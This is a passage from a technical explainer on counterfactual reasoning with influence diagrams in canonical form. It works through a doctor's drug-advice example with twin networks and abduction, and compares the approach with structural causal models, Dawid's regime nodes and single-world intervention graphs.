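The running example needs a distribution over each mapping variable. Suppose the patient is a complier with probability 0.6, an always taker with probability 0.2 and a never taker with probability 0.2, and there are no defiers. Suppose also that the drug helps him with probability 0.4 and hurts him with probability 0.1, and that he is always cured with probability 0.3 and never cured with probability 0.2. Finally, assume that t(r) and c(t) are independent, so a patient's reaction to advice carries no information about his reaction to the drug. The probability of each kind of patient is then the product of the probabilities of his two reactions.

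| | Helped | Always cured | Never cured | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Always taker | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Never taker | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Defier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures reproduce the original tables. If the doctor recommends the drug, compliers and always takers take it (0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8). If she advises against it, only always takers take it (0.2). With the drug, patients recover if it helps them or if they are always cured (0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7). Without it, patients recover if they are always cured or if the drug would have hurt them (0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4).

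Canonical form gives the same cure rates, 0.64 and 0.46, but also shows what makes up the difference between them. Her advice affects only compliers. Of every 100 patients, recommending the drug instead of advising against it cures 24 who would otherwise have stayed ill and keeps 6 ill who would otherwise have recovered. The net gain is 18 in 100, the difference between the two rates.

The original tables do not determine this breakdown. If h is the probability that the drug hurts the patient, then probabilities of 0.3 + h for "helped", 0.4 − h for "always cured" and 0.3 − h for "never cured" give the same recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.4. The tables allow any h from 0 to 0.3, and the running example sets it at 0.1. The example also assumes that there are no defiers, although the tables allow up to 20 in 100, and that t(r) and c(t) are independent, which is a stronger claim than leaving out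 the arrow from r to c.

### The burden of assessment

A modeller who wants canonical form must therefore supply probabilities that the ordinary diagram does not need. For the link between r and t, Heckerman and Shachter count two independent probabilities in the ordinary diagram and three for t(r). The gap grows very quickly. If x has c possible values and the number of combinations of its parents' values is a, there are up to cᵃ functions from the parents to x. The modeller needs a probability for all but one of these functions, since the probabilities add up to 1. For a variable with two values, the numbers are as follows.

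| Parents with two values each | Probabilities in the ordinary table | Probabilities for the mapping variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 255 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 |

Nobody can assess 65,535 probabilities by reflection, so in practice canonical form depends on assumptions that reduce the number. One way to reduce it is to leave parents that are unresponsive to the decision out of the function. In Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 example, lung cancer depends on smoking and on a gene. A function of both would have sixteen possible values and require 15 probabilities. But since the decision to smoke cannot change the gene, the mapping variable can represent a function of smoking alone, with the gene as its parent. This requires six probabilities, three for carriers of the gene and three for non-carriers.

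The modeller may also be able to exclude some of the functions. If she is sure there are no defiers, only three types of patient remain, and the ordinary table determines their shares. The 0.2 who take the drug against advice are always takers, the 0.2 who refuse it when the doctor recommends it are never takers, and the rest are compliers.

Heckerman's assumption of component independence is the strongest. He splits a mapping variable into components, one for each value of its argument. The components of c(t) are the patient's outcome with the drug and his outcome without it. Neyman and Rubin had earlier used variables like these, each giving the result of one treatment. If the components are independent, the modeller can copy their probabilities from the ordinary diagram. In the running example, "helped" would have probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, "always cured" 0.28, "never cured" 0.18 and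 "hurt" 0.12. These are close to the figures used so far only because of how those figures were chosen. A patient who recovers without treatment is often healthier and so more likely to recover with it too, in which case assuming component independence would overstate how many patients the drug hurts.

### Howard's earlier form

Canonical form generalizes an idea of Howard's, one of the inventors of the influence diagram. He developed what is now called Howard Canonical Form to calculate the value of information, the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. He described it in "From influence to relevance to knowledge", a chapter in the 1990 proceedings of a May 1988 conference, according to the references in Howard and Matheson's retrospective.

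In Howard's form, a mapping variable can have only decisions as arguments. The doctor's diagram can therefore contain t(r) and c(r), but not c(t). Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper used Howard's name for a version that also allowed chance variables as arguments, but their 1995 article reserved it for the narrower form.

An advantage of the restriction is that Howard's form doesn't need an imaginary intervention on the patient, because the doctor really can give either recommendation. But it hides the drug's role and can require more probabilities. The twelve possible states of the doctor's problem require 11 probabilities, whereas t(r) and c(t) require three each if they are independent. Without that independence, their sixteen combinations would require 15, so the wider form needs fewer probabilities only if the modeller can justify independence or a similar assumption.

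She must also be able to think clearly about what she is assessing. Heckerman and Shachter regard mapping variables as ordinary uncertain quantities in principle, but admit that their counterfactual nature can be confusing, and refer readers to Howard's chapter for an assessment method that addresses the difficulty. Decision analysts also use the clarity test, which a variable passes if a clairvoyant who sees the past, present and future could tell us its value. "Cardiovascular status" fails until someone defines it, for instance as the average diameter of the patient's main coronary arteries a year from now.

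According to Heckerman and Shachter, mapping variables pass the clarity test because a clairvoyant could always observe them. To do so, she must know what would follow from a choice that nobody makes, as well as what will actually happen. The test is little help to anyone who doubts that there is a definite answer about what would happen to a particular patient under such a choice.

### Learning the probabilities from data

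If the probabilities are too hard to assess, it may be possible to estimate them from data. Heckerman worked out when standard methods for learning Bayesian networks can do this for a causal graph. He represents the graph as an influence diagram in canonical form with an atomic intervention on every variable.

The standard method adds the real cases to prior beliefs, which can be expressed as a number of imaginary cases. Suppose a doctor's prior beliefs about patients who take the drug are equivalent to two imaginary cases, one of which recovered. If 7 of the next 10 such patients recover, her estimate of the chance of recovery becomes (1 + 7) / (2 + 10), or about 0.67. If the records are complete and her prior beliefs about each probability are independent, she can update every table in the network separately this way.

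Mapping variables are harder to learn because each record reveals only one component. The record of a patient who took the drug and recovered doesn't show what would have happened without it, and no number of such records can show how the two outcomes are related. Heckerman therefore assumes component independence, even though he considers it plainly false for smoking. Someone who quit and still got cancer would probably also have got it if she had continued. The error does not affect the estimated chance of cancer for those who continue or quit, so the model can still predict the effect of either choice. Its answers are wrong only about how the two outcomes are related in the same person.

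Different mechanisms can also depend on each other. Heckerman's example is a circuit with two buffers in a row, each of which should pass on the voltage it receives. A buffer may work normally, always output zero, always output one, or invert its input. If the circuit can overheat, both may fail together, so finding one broken makes the other more likely to be broken. Adding temperature to the graph can make the mechanisms independent again, but each function then has another argument, and the records may not include temperature.

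When an experimenter sets a variable, the record contains no information about how that variable normally depends on its parents, so Heckerman removes the arrows into it before updating. For example, if the doctor secretly injects a patient with the drug, the patient's recovery counts towards the estimate for patients who take it, but the injection provides no information about how patients react to advice.

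Experiments matter even more when the direction of the arrows is uncertain. The graphs x → y and y → x can represent the same probabilities, and Heckerman says it is often reasonable to assume that observation alone gives no reason to prefer either. If one of the two graphs must be right, and the probability of y changes when we set x to different values, then x causes y.

Heckerman's last example concerns a gene that nobody can observe and that may predispose people to both heart disease and lung disease. He compares a graph in which heart disease also causes lung disease with one in which only the gene links them. He starts with equal odds and prior beliefs equivalent to 24 cases, then adds two patients who have both diseases. The probability of the graph with the extra arrow rises to 0.51. But either graph can produce any joint distribution of the two diseases, so the shift comes from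 how the method assigns prior beliefs to each graph's probabilities. Pearl suggested a different rule, under which graphs that can produce the same distributions of the observed variables get the same prior beliefs about them. Under that rule, the odds would stay even after adding the two patients.

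## How is a counterfactual question answered from the diagram?

With probabilities for the two mapping variables, the doctor can calculate how likely it is that the patient who took the treatment on her recommendation and recovered would also have recovered if she had advised against it.

Heckerman and Shachter put such questions in a general form: if we chose D₁ and observed X, how probable would Y be if we had instead chosen D₂ and observed Z? D₁ and D₂ are two settings of the same decisions, and X, Y and Z are values of chance variables. In the doctor's question, D₁ is "recommend", X is "taken and cured", D₂ is "advise against" and Y is "cured". Z is empty because she assumes nothing about what she would have observed after advising against it.

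### Copying part of the diagram

The method puts both courses of events into one diagram in canonical form:

1. Copy every decision that differs between D₁ and D₂, and every chance variable that is responsive to those decisions. A prime marks the copies.
2. Keep a single node for every other variable, including the mapping variables. These nodes have arrows to the copies as well as to the originals.
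3. Give each copied chance variable the same deterministic function as its original.
4. Set the original decisions to D₁ and enter X on the original chance variables. Set the copied decisions to D₂ and enter Z, if there is any, on the copies.
5. Compute the probability of Y among the copies. Every decision now has a fixed value, so any standard algorithm for Bayesian networks will do.

In their 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter illustrated the method with a woman who has never smoked, has eaten well, and has neither lung cancer nor heart trouble. She asks how likely she would have been to get lung cancer if she had smoked and eaten poorly. The diagram needs a second copy of her two decisions and their effects on her health, but not of her genotype, because neither decision can change it. If she learns that she carries a gene for lung cancer, she enters this in the diagram once, and it applies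 to both the actual and the hypothetical course of events.

### The doctor's patient

In the doctor's diagram, r, t and c have copies r′, t′ and c′. The atomic intervention on t stays idle throughout and needs no copy. The patient's reaction to advice, t(r), and his reaction to the drug, c(t), each remain a single node. So t′ depends on r′ and t(r), and c′ depends on t′ and c(t).

The patient took the drug on a recommendation, so he is a complier or an always taker. He recovered with the drug, so it helped him or he is always cured. Before the evidence, t(r) and c(t) were independent, and here each observation bears on only one of them. The doctor can therefore update them separately:

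- P(complier) = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, which leaves 0.25 for always taker.
- P(helped) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) = 4/7, which leaves 3/7 for always cured.

Now suppose she had advised against the treatment. An always taker would have taken it anyway and recovered, exactly as he did. A complier would have gone without, and would have recovered only if he is always cured. The answer is therefore

P(c′ = yes) = 0.75 × 3/7 + 0.25 × 1 = 4/7, or about 0.57.

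For a new patient whom she advises against the treatment, the chance of recovery is only 0.46. The difference comes from what she has learned about the original patient. The answer to the counterfactual question depends on which of four possible results she saw after her recommendation.

| Result after the recommendation | Probability of this result | Chance of recovery had she advised against it |
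|---|---|---|
| taken, cured | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| taken, not cured | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| not taken, cured | 0.08 | 1 |
| not taken, not cured | 0.12 | 0 |

The average answer, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.46. The last two rows contain only never takers, who do the same thing whatever she says, so their counterfactual outcome equals their actual one.

Most of the rise from 0.46 to 0.57 comes from the always takers. A new always taker has a 0.7 chance of recovering, but this patient, if he is one, has already recovered on the drug. For compliers, the chance of recovering without the drug rises only from 0.4 to 3/7, or about 0.43, because the evidence rules out patients who never recover but also those who would have recovered only without the drug.

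To find the probability that the patient would have recovered without the drug, the doctor leaves her recommendation as it was and copies the atomic intervention on t, setting the copy to "keep him from taking it". Even an always taker then goes without the drug, and the probability is 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who wants to know whether the drug made the difference needs this figure rather than the 0.57 that applies to her advice.

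### What the plain diagram leaves out

If we apply the same procedure to the plain chain r → t → c, we have to copy everything, because both t and c are responsive to the recommendation. This gives two chains with no node in common. Nothing the doctor observes in one can change the probabilities in the other, so the answer is 0.46 whatever happened to the patient.

If she shares t(r) between the two chains but gives each chain its own c(t), she assumes that the patient would react to advice in the same way, but that his reaction to the drug is a fresh draw from the population. The answer is then 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475. It is 0.57 only when the chains share both variables. The ordinary tables are the same in all three cases, so she cannot learn from them which variables stay fixed when the choice changes. In the coin bet, a winner would certainly have lost if he had bet the other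 way, but the plain diagram gives him a one-half chance of winning.

Heckerman and Shachter explain that canonical form supplies the missing information in two ways. The decisions cannot change the unresponsive variables, and each responsive variable is the same function of its parents whichever choice is made.

Balke and Pearl make the same point with an example about a party in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013), a 1994 conference paper later put online. Bob comes with probability 0.9 if Ann comes, and stays away with probability 0.9 if she stays away. Tonight neither is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? He may miss parties that Ann attends only because he is sometimes ill or busy. Or he may sometimes be angry with her and do the opposite of what she does. In the second case, he can't be angry tonight, because he stayed away when she did, so he would certainly have come if she had.

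For the case of illness, Balke and Pearl give an answer of 90%, but the exact figure is about 89%. If he is never spiteful, the two probabilities imply that out of 100 occasions he follows Ann's lead on 80, comes regardless on 10 and cannot come on 10. His absence tonight rules out the 10 occasions when he comes regardless, and he follows Ann's lead on 80 of the remaining 90. Balke and Pearl conclude that we need information about the mechanisms behind the conditional probabilities as well as the probabilities themselves.

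### Twin networks

Balke and Pearl's own method, also from 1994, uses what is now called a twin network. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and an outside random term. One copies every variable that has an equation and lets each copy share its original's random term. One enters the observations on the original variables. To represent the supposition, one cuts all arrows into the copy of the variable in question and sets that copy to the supposed value. *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) states that, with the arrows cut, the counterfactual probability is an ordinary conditional probability in the twin network.

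In the doctor's case, t(r) and c(t) serve as the random terms for t and c. The twin network therefore has the same shared nodes and functions as the diagram above, and it also gives 4/7.

The methods differ in how much of the diagram they copy. A twin network initially contains two copies of a patient's genotype, although they always agree unless the supposition changes his genes. Heckerman and Shachter use a single genotype node from the start. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which applies twin networks to medical diagnosis, builds the full network and then merges copies that always agree.

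Software for Bayesian networks also has to add the missing functions. According to *Interventions and counterfactuals*, part of the documentation for the statistical package bnlearn, the program must convert a Bayesian network into a structural causal model before it can answer counterfactual questions. It does this by splitting each node into random noise and a deterministic function, then connecting the noise to both the actual and counterfactual copies of the network.

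Both methods require the shared variables and the decisions to determine every other variable. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) examines this requirement for ProbLog, a language for writing logical rules with probabilities. ProbLog rules can be circular, and a given set of random facts may then be compatible with more than one outcome. The twin network is not valid for programs where this happens. Programs without circular rules never have this problem, and neither do influence diagrams, because their graphs are acyclic.

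### Abduction, action and prediction

Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes the calculation as three steps, which work without a second copy of anything:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the random terms.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the supposed value.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the changed equations and the updated probabilities.

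In the doctor example, the abduction step gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the patient's reaction to advice, and 4/7 and 3/7 for his reaction to the drug. The action step sets r to "advise against", and the prediction step yields 4/7 again. Pearl interprets the three steps as explaining the past in light of the evidence, changing the course of history as little as possible, and predicting what follows.

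The order matters because the evidence describes what actually happened. Pearl illustrates this with two sentences about Kennedy's assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". To judge the first, we keep the fact that Kennedy died and add the new information about Oswald. To judge the second, we rerun events with Oswald not shooting, so Kennedy's death is no longer given. In the twin network, the death is a fact about the original node, and its copy can take a different value.

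The three methods agree because each computes the same ratio. The numerator is the total probability of all states of the world that give X under D₁ and Y under D₂. The denominator is the total probability of all states that give X under D₁. For the doctor's patient, the denominator is 0.56. Removing the compliers whom the drug helps (probability 0.24) leaves 0.32 in the numerator, so the ratio is 0.32 / 0.56 = 4/7.

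The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in a structural causal model. For Heckerman and Shachter, the state of the world already determines what would follow from each choice, so the steps only compute a counterfactual that is already defined. On either view, the answer depends on how the modeller represents the random terms, which involves some assumptions that no data can test.

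A practical drawback of abduction is that evidence can make previously independent random terms dependent. Suppose the doctor hears that the patient recovered after her recommendation, but not whether he took the drug. If he recovers only with the drug, he must have taken it, so he cannot be a never taker. She therefore has to keep the probability of every combination of t(r) and c(t), which gives the correct answer of 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625. Updating each variable separately and multiplying the results would give 0.60.

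The full table here has only sixteen entries, but twenty mapping variables with four values each would have about a trillion combinations. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) notes that Balke and Pearl developed the twin network to avoid storing this joint distribution. The larger graph represents the dependencies, and the inference algorithm computes only what the query needs.

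### Evidence in both copies

The general query also allows evidence Z about the supposed course of events. For example, the doctor may ask how likely the patient would have been to recover if she had advised against the drug and he had not taken it. She enters "not taken" as evidence on t′, which rules out the always takers. Of the remaining compliers, 3/7 recover.

This answer equals the answer for keeping the patient from taking the drug only because t(r) and c(t) are independent in the running example. Observing that he would have followed her advice limits the question to compliers, whereas the intervention also applies to always takers. If the drug tended to help compliers more than always takers, the two answers would differ.

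Some combinations of evidence give no answer. If the patient refused the drug when she recommended it, only a defier would have taken it against her advice. The running example has no defiers, so the denominator of the ratio is zero.

A query can also concern an event that involves both copies, such as the patient recovering if the doctor recommends the drug and staying ill if she advises against it. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) describes adding a yes/no node, with c and c′ as its parents, that is "yes" only for that combination. For a patient about whom the doctor knows nothing yet, the probability of "yes" is 0.24, the share of patients who are compliers helped by the drug.

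The two copies can also represent different periods instead of two versions of the same one. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter considered someone who has not smoked for a year and wants to know her risk of lung cancer a year from now if she starts. She can use the same diagram, provided that the relationships in it do not change over the two years. One copy then contains the evidence about her past, and the other represents a future she can actually bring about.

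*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) extends this to any number of copies. Its example is a half adder, a circuit with two gates that adds two binary digits. An engineer sets one input high and the other low, and both outputs are correct. She then sets both inputs low, but the outputs do not change, so something is wrong. She wants to know what the outputs will be if she sets both inputs high. Answering this takes three copies of the circuit. The copies share a variable for the condition of each gate, which stays the same throughout, but each copy has its own variable for the source of the inputs, which may change between tests. More than two copies can also be useful for nested counterfactuals, in which one variable takes the value it would have had under another choice.

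### The cost of a second copy

A larger network takes longer to solve, but the running time of standard algorithms depends mainly on the network's treewidth, which measures how densely its nodes are connected. Roughly, an algorithm must handle w + 1 variables at once to solve a network of treewidth w. Han and colleagues show that if the original network has treewidth w, its twin has treewidth at most 2w + 1, which limits the increase in running time.

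With two-valued variables and a treewidth of 10, the largest table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. The twin's treewidth is at most 21, so its largest table has up to 2²² entries, or about 4.2 million, which is the square of 2,048. A counterfactual query therefore takes at most about the square of the number of operations an ordinary query takes. With N copies of a diagram of treewidth w, the treewidth is at most N(w + 1) − 1, so the limit on table size grows exponentially with N.

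These are worst cases. Han and colleagues also generated random networks with 50 to 300 nodes and compared the widths that practical methods achieved with and without the second copy. The twin network's width was always less than double the original's, and often much less.

The comparison leaves out the work of specifying all the functions and the probabilities of the random terms. For a modeller who starts from an ordinary influence diagram, this is likely to be the larger task, because mapping variables need many more probabilities than ordinary tables.

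### When a shared variable responds to the decision

The procedure relies on the modeller to decide correctly which variables are unresponsive. A mistake can change the counterfactual answer without changing any ordinary prediction.

Suppose that a third of the patients whom the doctor classes as always cured after a recommendation recover only because her confidence encourages them. They make up 10 in 100 of all patients, and if she advised against the drug, they would stay ill whether or not they took it. Suppose another 10 in 100 are contrary, meaning that they stay ill if she recommends the drug and recover if she advises against it, whether or not they take it. Neither trait is related to how patients react to advice.

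The recommendation's effects on the encouraged and contrary patients cancel out, so c(t) has the same distribution after either recommendation. The cure rates are still 0.64 and 0.46, and the chance of recovery is still 0.7 for patients who take the drug and 0.4 for those who don't. But c(t) is now responsive to the recommendation, although independent of it, as winning is in the coin bet.

A doctor who overlooks this will keep c(t) as a shared node and get 4/7 for the patient who took the drug and recovered. Some of the patients who match the evidence would have stayed ill if she had advised against the drug instead of encouraging them. Their total probability is 0.08, with 0.06 from compliers and 0.02 from always takers. Removing them lowers the numerator from 0.32 to 0.24, so the correct answer is 0.24 / 0.56 = 3/7.

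The doctor has to include the recommendation among the arguments of the mapping variable. The new variable, c(r, t), specifies whether the patient recovers under each of the four combinations of advice and treatment, and no decision changes it. The drawback is that c(r, t) has sixteen possible values, while c(t) had four. But if she gave each course of events its own c(t) instead, she could no longer use what she learned about the patient from his recovery. Balke and Pearl take a similar approach to patients' compliance in clinical trials. They assume that the treatment a patient is assigned does not change his disposition to comply, and they count any apparent effect as part of the disposition itself.

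## How does canonical form compare with structural equations and other causal graphs?

Canonical form and a structural causal model give the doctor the same answer to her counterfactual question. Heckerman and Shachter showed that each can be translated into the other. But the two differ in what the modeller must assume. Statisticians have since developed graphs that require weaker assumptions than either.

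### Structural equations

A structural causal model consists of an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the equations' random terms. In Pearl's version from 1993 and 1995, as Heckerman and Shachter present it, every variable x also has an atomic intervention, written x̂:

x = fₓ(parents of x, x̂, εₓ).

The random term εₓ is called a disturbance. If x̂ sets x to some value, x takes that value whatever its parents and disturbance are, so an intervention overrides one equation and leaves the others unchanged.

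Pearl's disturbances are exogenous (they come from outside the model) and independent of one another. Shpitser, Richardson and Robins (2020), in *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models*, note that only some authors include this independence in the definition of a structural causal model.

In the doctor's example, the disturbance of c could represent the patient's immune system, diet and everything else that affects his recovery. It may have millions of values, but each determines whether he recovers with the drug and whether he recovers without it. We can therefore sort them into four groups, which are the values of the mapping variable c(t): helped, always cured, never cured and hurt. Shpitser and colleagues similarly define a disturbance in general as the list of values its variable would take under each setting of that variable's direct causes. The equation then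 selects the entry for the setting that occurs.

### Translating between the two

Heckerman and Shachter's Theorem 6 gives the translation. Suppose the decisions consist of one atomic intervention for each chance variable and nothing else. Suppose also that in some directed acyclic graph of the chance variables, the parents of each x together with x̂ are a set of causes for x with respect to the decisions. Then every x satisfies

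x = fₓ(parents of x, x̂, x(parents of x, x̂)),

where x always takes the value that x̂ forces on it. The proof applies the procedure for building canonical form, taking the variables in an order that fits the graph. The result has the same form as Pearl's equation, with the following correspondence.

| Pearl's model | Canonical form |
|---|---|
| variable | chance variable |
| atomic intervention, undefined | atomic intervention, defined by limited unresponsiveness |
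| random disturbance | causal mapping variable |
| exogenous | unresponsive to the decisions |

The translation lets a modeller check whether a disturbance is exogenous in Pearl's sense by asking whether it would be the same whatever anyone chose. She can assess its probabilities by asking how many patients are compliers or how many the drug helps, and whether compliance and benefit are related.

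Conversely, we can write a canonical diagram as structural equations, even though canonical form allows decisions that are not atomic and variables on which nobody can intervene. We give each chance variable an intervention that always stays idle. Each decision becomes a variable whose intervention is never idle, so the doctor's r̂ must be set either to "recommend" or to "advise against". If two mapping variables depend on each other, we add a hidden common cause, such as a gene. Heckerman and Shachter say this last step works at least in practice.

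### An intervention for every variable

Structural equation models typically assume that interventions on all their variables are well defined, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2026) note in *Causal Inference*. Canonical form needs an atomic intervention only on a chance variable that is an argument of a mapping variable. In the doctor's diagram with a gene, t is the only such variable, so the doctor doesn't have to say what it would mean to set the gene or force a cure.

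The gas cylinder shows how the stronger assumption can fail. Suppose the gas exchanges no heat with its surroundings, so that each pressure corresponds to exactly one volume. Once we fix the top to set the volume, the weights no longer control the pressure. If a modeller draws an arrow from pressure to volume and includes an intervention on each, her equations allow both to be set to their highest values at once, which is physically impossible. In canonical form, she includes only the intervention she can make and draws the arrow to match. Heckerman and Shachter admit that the example does not strictly fit their framework, which covers only discrete variables.

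According to Shpitser and colleagues, Pearl has more recently allowed hypothetical interventions, even ones people cannot carry out. They object that it is then unclear whether removing an equation predicts anything, and how anyone could check the prediction. The same objection applies to Heckerman and Shachter's use of imaginary decisions, such as a therapy that changes only one gene.

### Counting probabilities

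Heckerman and Shachter argue that canonical form also requires fewer probabilities. They count the probabilities needed for the doctor's problem when it includes a gene, g, and every variable has two values.

| Model | Where the probabilities come from | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Structural equations | 1 for g, 15 for t(r, g), 15 for c(t, g) | 31 |
| Balke and Pearl's functional model, without g | 4 × 4 − 1 for t(r) and c(t) together | 15 |
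| Canonical form | 1 for g, 2 × 3 for t(r), 2 × 3 for c(t) | 13 |

In the structural equations, the gene is a direct cause of both t and c, so it is an argument of both functions, and each function needs 15 probabilities. In canonical form, the gene is a parent of t(r) and c(t), and each of these needs only six probabilities, three for carriers and three for non-carriers.

The structural equations need 18 more probabilities because t(r, g) and c(t, g) describe how the same patient would react both with the gene and without it. The extra probabilities matter only for working out what would have happened if the patient had had a different gene, and the doctor doesn't need to know that to make any of the decisions.

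Balke and Pearl's functional model is a structural causal model whose disturbances may depend on one another. A modeller can therefore leave out the gene and assess t(r) and c(t) jointly. But she then can't use the assumption that the two are independent given the gene, which reduces the number of probabilities she must assess in canonical form.

Canonical form needs slightly fewer probabilities than the functional model, but only because the gene has just two variants. With three variants, canonical form would need 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 probabilities, while the functional model would still need 15. The structural equations would need 2 + 63 + 63 = 128.

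### Independent disturbances

The running example assumes that t(r) and c(t) are independent, which is a stronger assumption than it seems. Suppose instead that the drug hurts no compliers but hurts 25% of the always takers and never takers. Compliers make up 60% of patients, so the drug still hurts 10% overall. Suppose also that patients of every type still recover with probability 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it.

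No experiment could distinguish this population from the original one. The doctor could give her advice, note what each patient was about to do, and then give or withhold the drug at random. She would find the same recovery rates among patients about to take it as among those about to refuse. But the counterfactual answer would be different for the patient who took the drug on her recommendation and recovered, because 4/7 of the compliers who recover with the drug would also recover without it, instead of 3/7. If she had advised against the drug, his chance of recovering would have been 0.75 × 4/7 + 0.25, or about 0.68, compared with 0.57 in the original example.

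The difference is a cross-world assumption, which concerns how the same person would fare under interventions that can't be carried out together. Saying that compliers are hurt as often as other patients is such an assumption, because it involves both recommendations and both treatments at once. Shpitser and colleagues compare Pearl's independent disturbances with a weaker model that Robins published in 1986. Robins assumes independence only among variables that belong to a single set of interventions, and experiments like the doctor's could in principle test that assumption. With three two-valued variables, all joined by arrows, Pearl's assumption removes 94 more free parameters than Robins's, and with four it removes 32,423 more.

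Canonical form allows mapping variables to be dependent, since the modeller can draw an arrow between t(r) and c(t). But if she leaves it out, she makes the full cross-world assumption. She cannot express Robins's weaker assumption with arrows between mapping variables alone.

### Adding a node for the regime

The statistician Philip Dawid avoids cross-world assumptions by leaving out mapping variables and disturbances. His augmented graph adds a square regime node, which indicates how a variable got its value. In the doctor's problem, the regime node Fₜ points to t and has three settings. When it is idle, the patient decides for himself whether to take the drug. When it is "yes", someone makes him take it, and when it is "no", someone keeps him from taking it. These three settings are the options of an atomic intervention, but c remains an ordinary chance node with a table of probabilities.

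Fₜ is not random, so it has no probabilities of its own. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, extends the idea of independence to such nodes. A variable is independent of Fₜ if its distribution is the same under every setting. If c is independent of Fₜ given t, then

P(c | t = yes, Fₜ = idle) = P(c | t = yes, Fₜ = yes).

The chance of recovery is then the same for patients who choose the drug as for patients who are made to take it. The running example satisfies this condition because both probabilities are 0.7.

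The condition fails in the earlier example, where half the patients carry a gene and only carriers follow the doctor's advice and benefit from the drug. Everyone who takes the drug recovers if the doctor recommends it and lets patients choose, but only half recover if the doctor makes everyone take it. Adding the gene to the graph, with arrows to t and c, solves the problem because the condition holds among carriers and non-carriers separately.

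A regime node can also settle the direction of an arrow, which independence alone could not do for the gas gauge. If we add a regime node pointing to the gauge, the fork gauge ← tank → mission implies that tampering with the gauge changes neither the tank nor the mission, while the chain gauge → tank → mission doesn't imply this. We can still reverse the arrow between tank and mission in the fork without changing any of the independences, so Dawid warns against reading a causal meaning into single arrows. Giving every variable a regime node would fix the direction of every arrow, but he says that modellers have to justify the many strong assumptions this involves.

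Dawid's notion of an effect is narrower than responsiveness. In his theory, one variable has a causal effect on another only if setting the first to different values changes the distribution of the second. The choice between betting on heads and betting on tails therefore has no effect on winning when the coin is fair, whereas Heckerman and Shachter count that choice as a cause.

The augmented graph can express what would happen to a new patient if someone gave him the drug, but not whether the drug cured a patient who took it and recovered. Dawid accepts that the second question requires something like a structural causal model, though he doubts that data can answer it.

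### Splitting the treated variable

Richardson and Robins introduced the single-world intervention graph in 2013. It also makes no cross-world assumptions, but it keeps the notation of potential outcomes, in which c(no) is the patient's outcome if someone keeps him from taking the drug. To draw the graph for this intervention:

1. Split t into a random half and a fixed half.
2. Let the random half keep the arrows into t. It represents what the patient was about to do.
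3. Let the fixed half keep the arrows out of t, and label it with the imposed value, "no".
4. Relabel the variables downstream of the fixed half, so that c becomes c(no).

The chain r → t → c then becomes two separate pieces, r → t and no → c(no). No trail connects t to c(no), so without the drug, patients who were about to take it would recover as often as those who were about to refuse it. If a gene affects both t and c, the trail t ← gene → c(no) remains active, and t and c(no) are independent only given the gene.

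If we also set the recommendation r, the usual labelling doesn't give c a second label, because no path leads from r to c after the split. Omitting the label means that the recommendation makes no difference to any patient's recovery once his treatment is fixed, just as in limited unresponsiveness. Richardson and Robins also describe a labelling that keeps every label and doesn't imply this about individual patients.

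Since t and c(no) are in the same graph, we can ask how patients who were about to take the drug would fare without it. This is part of what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated. In the example with carriers, giving the drug to everyone instead of no one cures half of all patients, but it cures every patient who would take it on the doctor's recommendation, all of whom are carriers.

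The graph for "no" does not contain c(yes), the outcome with the drug. In the running example, we can use this graph to find the chance that a patient who was about to take the drug would recover without it, which is 0.4. But we cannot use it to account for the fact that he recovered with the drug, which raises the chance to 3/7. Shpitser and colleagues note that such questions are still well defined in the underlying model, but the model's assumptions do not determine the answers.

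### The 2023 correspondence

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, showed how to match their graphs to Dawid's. The match requires a node, t*, for the treatment a patient would choose if nobody intervened. Dawid added t* to his theory in 2021, distinguishing it from t, the treatment the patient actually gets, and removed t* at the end of his construction. Richardson and Robins keep t* and remove t instead.

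If we then set the regime node to idle, we get the graph for the observed data. If we set it to "no", we get the single-world intervention graph for "no", except that the labels differ. The distribution of t* and c in the regime "no" corresponds to the distribution of t and c(no) in the split graph.

Richardson and Robins argue that Dawid needs t* even to tell a real causal finding from a coincidence. In their example, people who choose to take a dietary supplement have lower cholesterol, perhaps for other reasons. The manufacturer hires a company to run a trial and makes clear which result it wants, so the company adjusts its measuring software to reproduce the figures seen among people who chose for themselves. Cholesterol then has the same distribution whether people choose the supplement or are assigned it, so an augmented graph without t* is the same as the graph for an honest trial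 with no hidden common cause. Including t* adds the condition that, among people assigned the supplement, cholesterol does not depend on whether they would have chosen it anyway. A hidden common cause would violate this condition.

They remove t because t* and the regime already determine it, and d-separation can miss independences in a graph with deterministic nodes. Canonical form has the same drawback. If we know r and t(r), and nobody intervenes on t, we know t, so we learn nothing more about c by observing t. But the arrow from t to c keeps the trail between them active, so d-separation misses this independence.

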